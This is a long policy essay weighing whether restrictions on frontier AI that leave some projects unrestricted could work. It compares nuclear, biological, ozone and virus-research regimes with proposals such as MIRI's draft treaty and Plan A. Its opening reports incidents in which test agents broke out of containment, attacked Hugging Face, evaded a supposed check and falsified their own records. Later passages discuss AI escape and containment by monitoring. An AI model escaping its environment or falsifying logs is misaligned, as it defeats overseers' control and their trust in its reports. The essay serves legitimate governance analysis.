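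The incidents appear clustered partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted others to check, so most of the disclosures came within three weeks of one another. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May. The announcement and the checks that followed also made the projects safer. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review, and Irregular disabled the faulty scenario. Even a covert project could learn from public reports like these.

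The incidents therefore give good reason to reject the assumption that projects fail fully independently of each other, at least for failures to keep models inside a test. They do not show the chance of a shared flaw that ends in catastrophe, which is the shared-flaw term in the common-cause formula.

### Two readings

Supporters of a near-total ban can point out that several of the world's best-funded developers and a government AI safety institute lost control of agents within about four months. These organisations had security teams and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, yet some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months. A secret laboratory in a hurry would probably do no better, and outsiders might never learn which project was responsible.

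Defenders of partial restrictions can reply that no known incident caused a catastrophe, and that fairly ordinary defences worked. Hugging Face detected the intruders and locked them out, a software registry automatically removed the malicious package, and a volunteer rejected the malicious code. The developers could also fix many of the causes. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But that rate is not very reassuring when a single company runs over 100,000 tests, and the attack on Hugging Face ended partly by luck.

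The incidents are strong evidence that outside organisations cannot rely on a developer to contain its own models, but much weaker evidence about whether the world could contain a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. They wrote out their plans in text that investigators could read, and they spent days of work evading a check that did not exist. A superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses. But the agents' actions do not show how a more capable system would get from breaking into servers to causing a catastrophe. OpenAI also did not include in the scope of the independent investigation whether its agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

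The record is also limited to what people noticed. Wijk and colleagues examined the records of roughly 1,300 agents and found that at least 96 of the agents had falsified entries in them. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. To review so much material in six days, they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

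## What past bans with gaps achieved

No government has yet enforced a ban on frontier AI, but governments have restricted other dangerous technologies for decades, nearly always with gaps. Well-documented cases include nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-destroying gases and risky experiments on viruses. In each of these, somebody stayed outside the rule or broke it, and no global catastrophe followed. The reasons none followed differ by case, and only some would apply to AI.

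### Nuclear weapons

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to build any, and in return they can get help with nuclear power. The five also promised to negotiate towards complete disarmament, but they still have nuclear weapons.

As far as anyone knows, no state has built a nuclear bomb while bound by a promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to do so. India, Israel and Pakistan built bombs without joining the treaty. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built a small arsenal outside the treaty and dismantled it before joining. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. About a dozen other states seriously pursued the bomb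 and gave up, often under foreign pressure.

Iraq nearly showed that a member could cheat successfully. It ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s while international inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the inspectors learned how much they had missed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Later in the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections even though it no longer had an active programme, so other governments could not tell whether it had abandoned the programme or was hiding it.

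The treaty works as well as it does largely because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the type that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and concentrating it takes an industrial plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor. Exporters can refuse to sell the equipment, and inspectors can weigh the material. The basic physics has been public for decades, but a government that knows how to build a bomb still cannot do so without several kilograms of one of these metals. Proposals to control AI through chips rely on a similar bottleneck.

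No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A new nuclear state has a small arsenal and faces others that could destroy it in return. North Korea's bombs protect it from invasion but have not let it conquer South Korea, though they might have if the United States had no nuclear weapons. Existing arsenals limit what a violator can gain. A secret extra 500 warheads would change little between rivals allowed 1,500 each, but could let one dominate the other if both had agreed to keep none. Similarly, a small hidden cluster of chips would be worth more after a complete shutdown of AI.

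### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own germ weapons programme. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* dates the expansion to a year after the signing. The expansion took place through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed 50,000 people at 52 sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 1,000 and 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. The Federation's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes how Soviet researchers also spent years trying to combine genetic material from different organisms into a new virus.

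In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. It killed 68 people, according to The Guardian (2001). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists were not convinced. The biologist Matthew Meselson grew more doubtful when an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk said he had noticed nothing extraordinary, according to the National Security Archive. Other scientists pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, which could also have leaked anthrax. The argument lasted until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, told President George H. W. Bush that the accusation was true.

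Defectors revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989 and described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek defected in 1992 and gave more details.

Scher favours relying on informants to expose covert AI projects, and this case gives that idea mixed support. Informants exposed Biopreparat, but only after about 16 years, even though tens of thousands of people worked there. Many of them may not have known there was anything to report. Pasechnik himself told interviewers that for a long time he did not know his work violated the convention. A covert AI project would need far fewer people and might need only a few years.

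The known harm was small mainly because the germ that escaped was anthrax, which hardly ever passes from one person to another. The outbreak therefore did not spread beyond those exposed to the source. The Soviet programme also produced smallpox, which does spread between people, and a similar accident with smallpox could have killed many more. As far as anyone knows, Soviet leaders never used Biopreparat's weapons in a war. The convention did little to limit the damage, so the case is weak evidence that a ban with gaps keeps people safe.

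### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, depletes the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out such gases in stages, and since 2010 there should have been essentially no new production of CFC-11 for uses that release it into the air. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions were rising again. Rigby explains in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that the amount in the atmosphere was still falling, but more slowly since 2013. According to EFCTC, a European industry body, Montzka and colleagues estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

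Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of CFC-11 carried by the wind, and researchers used weather models to work out where the air had come from. Roughly half of the global increase came from eastern China, where investigators found foam manufacturers using the banned gas. The violators had gone unnoticed for about five years. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and global emissions fell back to about their earlier level by 2019, soon after scientists reported the increase.

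Sources partly disagree about how much harm they did. EFCTC puts the addition to chlorine in the stratosphere at about 1 per cent and says that the effect on the ozone layer's recovery would not be significant even if the emissions continued. In Technology Networks' *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again*, Montzka expects minor damage if governments stop the source soon but substantial delays in recovery if they do not. Either way, no single factory could have destroyed the ozone layer, and the damage grew tonne by tonne, which left years to respond.

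Detection was also unusually easy. Escaped CFC-11 mixes into air that any country can sample, so others could discover the breach without any government having to let inspectors in. An AI training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but it leaves no lasting trace in the atmosphere.

### Experiments on dangerous viruses

The fourth restriction had gaps by design. Virologists had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which they use as a stand-in for humans. On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017.

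About 18 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) may have fallen within the definition, according to Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The US government asked scientists with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily, and it had no power over work that other countries paid for. The NIH itself kept assessing and funding some of these experiments during the pause, according to its director in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

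#### The risk per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby, who supported the pause, estimated one laboratory's yearly chance of starting a pandemic. American records for 2004 to 2010 showed four staff infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Models of a transmissible flu gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would set off global spread. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year for each laboratory.

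They put the deaths from such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion, although multiplying the low ends of the ranges they list for infection and fatality gives about 17 million. The high estimate exceeds the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom would count as devastating civilisation.

To scale the figure up, you can use the same formula as for independent AI projects, with laboratory-years in place of projects. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, cite a count of 14 laboratories that were working on airborne bird flu in 2017. The table shows the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years:

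| Laboratories | At 0.01% per laboratory-year | At 0.1% per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.2% |

As with low-risk AI projects, closing half of the 14 laboratories removes about half of the danger. Halving the risk at each laboratory works equally well. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, which used a virus resembling the original strain of Covid-19, an infected worker had a 42 per cent chance of starting an outbreak of at least 50 cases. Testing the staff once a week lowered this to 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the quality of the tests and how quickly infected people were isolated. That reduces the danger about as much as closing a third to a half of the laboratories.

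The formula also gives a rough idea of what the American pause achieved. If all 18 projects had stopped for three years and each was as risky as one laboratory, the pause would have avoided a 0.5 to 5 per cent chance of a pandemic. Nobody could detect a benefit of that size by checking whether a pandemic happened. The work might also have moved abroad, which would have reduced the benefit.

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied the formula to ten laboratories working for ten years. If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape per year, there is an 18 per cent chance that a germ escapes at least once, though most escapes would not cause a pandemic. Their worst case assumes a 2.4 per cent annual chance of escape from each laboratory, a figure from an early government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory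 in Kansas, and a 30 per cent chance that an escape starts a pandemic. They multiply the resulting 91 per cent chance of at least one escape by 30 per cent to get a 27 per cent chance of a pandemic. But this counts only one escape, and their assumptions imply more than two on average. If each escape could start a pandemic, the chance of a pandemic rises to 51 per cent.

#### The dispute over the estimate

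The virologist Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these figures ignored the precautions in laboratories like his own in Rotterdam. None of the four recorded infections involved a virus, he pointed out, so the rate for viruses should be below one in 2,044 laboratory-years, or one in 70,000 person-years. He then reduced the risk step by step:

- Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs make an infection at least 10 times less likely.
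- Vaccination prevents 65 per cent of the remaining infections, and antiviral drugs prevent 80 per cent of those still left.
- Vaccines and drugs make an infected worker 100 times less infectious.
- Quarantine reduces the chance of passing on the virus another 100 times.
- The altered viruses spread at most half as well between people as pandemic flu does.

By this calculation, an infection at his laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is more than three million times lower than even Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate.

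Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered that finding no viral infections does not show that the rate is close to zero. By a common statistical rule, a record of no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent, which is not much below the 0.2 per cent they had used. They also said that Fouchier had no data for his factor of 10 or for the effect of quarantine, and that vaccines and drugs would make a worker only 5 to 8 times less infectious. In three recent accidents at an American government agency, staff had sent out dangerous material that they wrongly believed to be safe, so precautions in the original laboratory could not protect the people who received it.

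The reply convincingly disputes Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years. He multiplies his safeguards as if each would fail independently, but an unnoticed infection would make both the drugs and the quarantine fail. His broader point is still reasonable, since an exceptionally careful laboratory should be safer than an average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that risk assessors should take such precautions into account. But a laboratory's precautions protect the world only from its own accidents, and Fouchier himself wanted the research to resume only where laboratories adopted safeguards comparable to his.

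The consultancy Gryphon Scientific separately estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent annual chance that an accident anywhere in this American research causes a pandemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) doubles this range to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to cover other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year for the world. Estimates are far apart even in this field, which has decades of accident records. Frontier AI has no comparable record for calculating a risk per project-year.

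No one has shown that the kind of experiment that was paused has caused a pandemic, although the origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute. Klotz and Sylvester attribute the 1977 flu pandemic to a laboratory, while Fouchier says nobody knows what happened. In July 2026 the American government adopted a stricter rule that bars federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home and abroad, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Foreign governments can still fund such work.

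### Would a violation be survivable with AI?

These regimes could tolerate violators because the world could survive a single violation. People disagree about whether it could survive one unrestricted project that built a superintelligence, and they cannot settle that question from history.

Each case fits a different view of AI. If other AI systems could hold a rogue one in check, a violator would be like North Korea, dangerous but contained. If the danger lies in millions of decisions to replace people with AI, one violator would matter about as little as one foam factory. If a project could kill billions but probably won't in any given year, it resembles a virus laboratory, and each closure helps. None of the four cases matches Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence. A virus laboratory comes closest in scale of harm, but with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year,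 it would most likely operate for centuries without causing one.

The record is also skewed. Governments that quietly drop a technology leave little evidence, so restraint may be more common than it appears. But if a violation had ever destroyed civilisation, nobody would be here to study it. So the fact that every known violation was survivable is weaker evidence than it seems that future ones would be, especially with a technology that poses new dangers.

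### Is AI easier or harder to restrict?

A ban on frontier AI would be easier to agree on and enforce, in some ways, than bans on the other technologies. Chip makers are few and frontier training sites are large, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building. No country has a superintelligence yet, so none would have to give one up. Even leaders who planned to cheat would want everyone else stopped, so they would have a reason to support inspections abroad.

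Chips are a less secure bottleneck than plutonium. A thief can multiply stolen AI model weights by copying a file, which is impossible with plutonium. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability has also been falling severalfold every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this. Chip controls could therefore resemble nuclear controls at first and become more like controls on germs later, when small groups could work with ordinary equipment.

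Inspectors also know what to look for at a nuclear site. Nobody builds a working bomb by accident, but an AI company might cross the dangerous threshold without knowing where it was. Governments will be less willing to let foreign inspectors into data centres than into reactors, because data centres hold military intelligence and the private files of thousands of companies, while reactors hold few secrets unless their owners are cheating.

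The largest difference may be that a near-total ban on superintelligence would have to bind the most powerful states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons, and they used their power to stop others from getting any. Nuclear weapons also earn no profit, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. But AI companies expect enormous profits from more capable systems and would lobby against a ban, though they could still sell the weaker AI it allowed.

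An AI ban that worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a considerable achievement, but it might still not be enough. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, six years after the treaty opened for signature. If one project can cause a catastrophe, an AI ban with a similar record would have protected against it for six years.

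## What each proposed restriction assumes

MIRI's draft treaty borrows much of its structure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues think it would need a better record, because a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Other proposals would tolerate some unrestricted projects, or any number of them, because their supporters expect to deter the dangerous ones, stay ahead of them or survive the damage.

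### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft limits the size of a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

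Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They instead limit the size of training runs, with the main limit set slightly below near-frontier runs in August 2025 to leave a margin for better methods. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

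Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site, where inspectors could check its use. Under favourable conditions, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the main limit of 10^24. The limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is easier to break because the same chips would reach it in about ten weeks. Someone could download a published model small enough for 16 chips and train it past that limit without being inspected.

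The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help developers spread training over many sites, or lead to better AI chips. Governments would forbid the most dangerous research and monitor the rest.

If members had credible evidence of a violation, they would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the site, whether or not the host country had joined the treaty. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

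### Why some countries could stay out

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, warns that a single reckless project outside the treaty could make everyone else's sacrifice pointless. It also says that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker". These claims are compatible because partial adoption refers to which countries join, while the warning is about individual projects.

A country with few advanced chips and no way to make more cannot run a frontier project, so its refusal to sign does little harm. The coalition would need the United States, China, any other country that owns a very large number of chips, and the few countries that control the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, whose existing chips would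 gradually wear out.

If a country outside the treaty kept 10,000 H100s and ran them at 30 per cent of capacity, it would need about 420 years to do the 4 × 10^28 operations used to create a superintelligence in the *AI 2027* scenario. But if better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, then after five years the same chips could do the job in less than two years. Controlling chips therefore delays a small outsider, but the length of the delay depends on how well the research ban works.

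The MIRI team admits that countries outside the treaty could keep improving chips and algorithms, which could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage. It expects this to take many years for a country with few chips. The work would go faster if experts moved there, because so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful would make a difference. The team wants treaty members to discourage such moves and to make clear that anyone who does forbidden research abroad risks arrest.

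An outside project could also destroy the treaty without coming close to superintelligence. If members were not sure they could stop it, those with their own chips might leave and join the race. Scher and colleagues let members keep their chips so that people can go on using today's AI. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild. A less drastic option is to fit each large cluster with a switch that lets the other side shut it down permanently.

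The draft's rules for surprise inspections are another weakness. An executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, the two countries best able to run a covert project. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do. The other country would still have its spies and informants, and a refusal would look suspicious.

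The team's reassurance is reasonable for most countries that might stay outside the coalition, but not for a superpower. If China refused to join, or the United States left, the coalition would not control enough chips for the team's reasoning to work.

### Plan A and its ceiling

Plan A would let many companies keep working at the frontier of AI, all under enforced limits. Companies could train and run advanced AI only in inspected data centres, and could not build systems above a ceiling that the United States and China would raise together. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models. If its estimates are right, it can tolerate a covert project with about 1 per cent of the world's chips for roughly a decade.

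Plan A assumes that people can survive a failure by AI systems below its capability ceiling, and that governments can tell where to put that ceiling. Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that people might keep control of systems as capable as top human experts even if those systems had the wrong aims. Guards and slow connections would keep the systems inside their data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. If one did escape, people would be ready to bargain with it. Alexander says that none of this would work on a superintelligence.

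Alexander gives several reasons for not simply stopping. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. Russia suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make cheating easy. A long delay would also leave people without AI's help against other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. So while the deal lasts, he wants enormous numbers of expert-level AIs to work on how to make a superintelligence safe.

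Plan A could also collapse, since it estimates only about an even chance of lasting until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, a 10,000-fold increase would make research 100 times faster. After a collapse, companies could do a year's work in less than four days. Gan's assumption may not hold over so large a range, but even a much smaller increase in speed would leave governments little time to negotiate a new deal.

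A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that the plan does not say how the two governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think this is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten each other until they agree to ban it. Each country could destroy the other's computing power but would lose its own, much like nuclear deterrence. But radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas a government deciding whether an AI project had become dangerous would have to rely on experts who disagree.

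The critic also doubts that China would accept such an intrusive deal. In the scenario, China agrees because it is falling behind, but the critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow. One of the plan's authors replies that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The author admits that the two governments would have to work out disputes case by case, but thinks even that would be a significant improvement on an unregulated race.

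### The case for a shutdown

The AI Futures Project's alternative, Plan S, would stop frontier training and research on better algorithms. A stricter version would also dismantle the chip supply chain. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a reader asks why politicians with enough support for Plan A would not use it to achieve Plan S instead. The reader was appalled that Plan A would hand power to AI in little more than a decade. Alexander describes this handover as giving AI systems that people have come to trust the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to set policy.

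Plan S, a temporary shutdown, assumes that governments can keep AI progress stopped for long enough and that people can find a safe way forward without help from more capable AI. A ban on all progress cannot last forever, so the world would eventually have to choose again, but a shutdown could still be worthwhile if people used the time well. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using it to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter researchers could attempt the problem later.

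Another argument for a shutdown is about political power. A participant in the discussion of Plan A argues that any plan for governments to supervise powerful AI has a close variant in which those governments drop the protections for everybody else, and that they would always gain by switching to it. For example, Plan A would let people use AI without the provider keeping any record, on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. It would allow up to 100 billion, a million times as many, for uses without that privacy protection.

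The author who answered these criticisms agrees that only Plan S could plausibly be considered less frightening than Plan A on surveillance, but adds that Plan A would still work with much more private use and that its openness would help the public notice abuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". Such disclosure would make companies easier to supervise, but it would not stop governments from misusing what they learned.

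The choice between the plans depends mostly on whether people can safely use AI as capable as the best human experts. If they can, Plan A gets years of valuable research out of an agreement that may not last. If they can't, governments under Plan A would license the systems that cause the catastrophe, and finding every covert project would not prevent it.

### One project for the whole world

A ban could instead exempt a single laboratory that many governments run together. Like the lone lab in Gan's model, it would have no rival to beat and so no reason to hurry. Governments would share the benefits, and AI researchers would have somewhere legal to work. The ban would still need inspectors, because some people might join an underground lab instead. A commenter on *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* asks why anyone would do so unless they were reckless or wanted to take over the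 world, but such people exist, and others might distrust the governments in charge.

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that pooling everyone's knowledge would not change that, just as many alchemists working together still could not turn lead into gold. This answers anyone who expects cooperation alone to be enough. But the analogy is imperfect, because alchemists failed at something chemistry cannot do, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI. A patient international laboratory might make some of the missing discoveries, provided it could do so without building anything too dangerous.

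Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the laboratory's managers would keep refusing dangerous experiments. Operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test three times before the attempt that destroyed the reactor, and NASA had postponed the space shuttle Challenger's last flight three times. Yudkowsky and Soares think people find a fourth delay too embarrassing. Two famous disasters are weak evidence for this, because tests that managers postponed four times and then cancelled don't become famous. But the worry is sound. If the laboratory received 1,000 proposals for fatal experiments over several decades, and its managers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly approving each, there would be a 63 per cent chance that they approved at least one.

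One project can take as many risks as a whole industry if it runs long enough. Scher and colleagues would accept a globally monitored project later, once researchers had spent years successfully solving safety problems. They disagree with supporters of an international laboratory mainly about whether to open it before or after that work.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a moratorium would work. Militaries want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and without a way to check compliance, each government would assume that the others were continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues do agree that a single loss of control could endanger everyone. Instead of a moratorium, they would rely on rival states to sabotage any project that threatened to give one country lasting dominance.

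They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government that feared a rival's project would first spy on it. It might then bribe an insider to spoil the training data or damage the model's weights, and if that failed, attack the cooling or power supply. Missiles would be a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers could do little to protect themselves, since a huge underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

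The threat of sabotage works best against a national programme to build superintelligence, such as an American version of the Manhattan Project in a desert compound that satellites could easily see. It works less well against other kinds of project. A rival can't sabotage a covert project it hasn't found. A company that crossed the dangerous threshold by accident might look like the ordinary AI service providers that Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave alone. The threat also depends on governments acting rationally, so Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on chip controls to keep the technology from terrorists and small pariah states.

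Saboteurs would also have to act quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI systems doing AI research could compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a spy's report that was three months old would miss two and a half years' worth of progress. If the project had already produced a system able to copy itself elsewhere, destroying the data centre would not be enough to stop it.

Sabotage could also start a war, particularly if one government misread another's intentions. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. With inspections added, deterrence starts to resemble MIRI's draft treaty, which also resorts to sabotage and air strikes if nothing else works. The main difference is that the treaty's members would attack on evidence that someone was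 trying to build superintelligence in breach of published limits, whereas under deterrence each government would decide for itself when a rival had become too dangerous.

Many projects can exist under this arrangement as long as none comes close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to postpone superintelligence and give rivals a reason to agree on inspections. They do not expect it to last for decades.

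### Pauses, promises and defences

A company can also pause on its own, as OpenAI did for a time in September 2026. This leaves every other project running. A pause can still help a lot if the danger comes from a fault in that company's models or security, because it gives the company time to fix the fault. It helps much less if other companies' models have the same fault. A company that is losing customers to its rivals also has a strong reason to resume before it has fixed the problem.

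The White House Accord on Super Intelligence assumes that companies can build powerful AI safely if outsiders check their work. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how capable AI systems may become, so the six companies that signed it remain unrestricted projects. Audits could catch careless mistakes, such as leaving an internet connection open during a test, but would do little about a flaw nobody knows how to detect. The accord also doesn't cover companies or governments that haven't signed it.

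Others would prepare society for powerful AI instead of restricting who may build it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects to Plan A on similar grounds. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error, but says he has seriously misrepresented it. Trial and error works well for most technologies, but relying on it for powerful AI assumes that the world would survive each error.

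If defences always kept up with new technologies, the world could tolerate any number of unrestricted projects. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, perhaps a new method of manipulating people. They offer no calculation to support this, and a dangerous technology does not always lead to catastrophe; nuclear weapons so far have not.

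Better defences would also help alongside a ban by limiting the harm from projects that inspectors missed, but governments would be gambling if they relied on defences instead of a ban.

### Could a ban make things worse?

*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* argues that a ban might only change who builds superintelligence, without preventing it. If law-abiding companies stopped, an underground laboratory could build it first and would probably be less careful. The MIRI team acknowledges a similar danger when only some countries join a treaty, because the most responsible developers slow down while reckless ones continue.

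In a reply to the essay, a defender of the ban separates the chance that an underground project exists from the chance that it finishes first. Secret projects can already form, since there are few controls to stop them. A ban would make them harder to staff and supply, so there would probably be fewer of them. But with the leading companies no longer competing, each remaining project might have a better chance of finishing first, especially if the ban were poorly enforced.

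Some simple arithmetic shows when the objection succeeds. Let a be the risk of catastrophe without a ban, c the risk if a covert project builds superintelligence, and s the chance that one does so despite the ban. While the ban lasts, it lowers the risk if:

s × c < a

Suppose a ban leaves a 10 per cent chance that someone covertly builds superintelligence, and that a covert builder would have a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk under the ban is then 9 per cent, which is much better than a 30 per cent risk without a ban but worse than a 5 per cent one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that careful and careless builders alike would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, so they consider any ban that might prevent superintelligence better than none. The objection that a ban could increase the risk is therefore strongest for people who trust today's leading companies and doubt that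 inspectors would find a hidden rival.

The calculation leaves out the danger that would return when the ban ended and the period before it began, when companies that saw it coming might rush to finish first. The defender of the ban expects some rushing but thinks it would be less dangerous now than later because today's systems are weaker. Companies might also become more careful, to persuade governments that a ban was unnecessary. The defender admits it is unclear which effect would be larger.

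A ban on publishing AI research could also slow safety work, since a discovery that makes a model easier to understand may also make it easier to improve. Defenders of the ban reply that governments already employ scientists on secret research in many fields and could do the same for the most sensitive safety work. Most of the secrecy would apply to chips, algorithms and model design. But a secret safety programme would probably have fewer researchers than an open one, and researchers in an underground laboratory would not see its results.

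This disagreement is largely about how hard superintelligence is to build. The essay says it is fairly easy and that a small group could use open-weight models as components. Inspectors would then have little chance of finding every such group. The defender expects the work to require large resources for some time, which would give a ban a reasonable chance of working.

A government that signed a ban might also assume that a secret project existed somewhere and start its own to beat it. The defender reports that some people outside MIRI would recommend this, while MIRI would not. If several governments reasoned this way, the ban would lead them to start the kind of covert projects they feared.

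### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it forbids | Unrestricted projects it can tolerate | Main premise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, large unmonitored chip clusters, and research towards superintelligence | None with many chips, though countries without chips may stay out | Superintelligence requires chips that a coalition can control | Much cheaper training, or cheating or withdrawal by the United States or China |
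| Plan A | AI above a shared ceiling, and advanced AI outside inspected sites | A small covert project, for about a decade | People can control expert-level AI, and progress depends heavily on computing power | Escape of expert-level AI, or a collapse of the deal after chips have multiplied |
| Plan S | Frontier training and research on better algorithms | None, and even a fairly small one could matter | Governments can keep AI stopped until people find a safe way forward | Loss of political support, or a discovery that needs little hardware |
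| One international project | Frontier work anywhere else | None outside the shared laboratory | Researchers who don't have to hurry can learn to make superintelligence safe | A fatal experiment that its managers approve, or a rival that inspectors miss |
| Threat of sabotage | Nothing by law, but rivals attack attempts at dominance | Many, if none comes close to superintelligence | Governments can recognise a dangerous project and stop it in time | A project that is hidden, very fast or run by people whom threats do not deter |
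| Pause by one company | That company's own work | All the others | The danger comes mainly from that company, or its rivals will follow | Rivals that continue, or pressure to resume |
| White House Accord | No level of capability | All of them | Companies can build powerful AI safely if auditors check their work | A flaw that auditors cannot detect, or a developer that has not signed |
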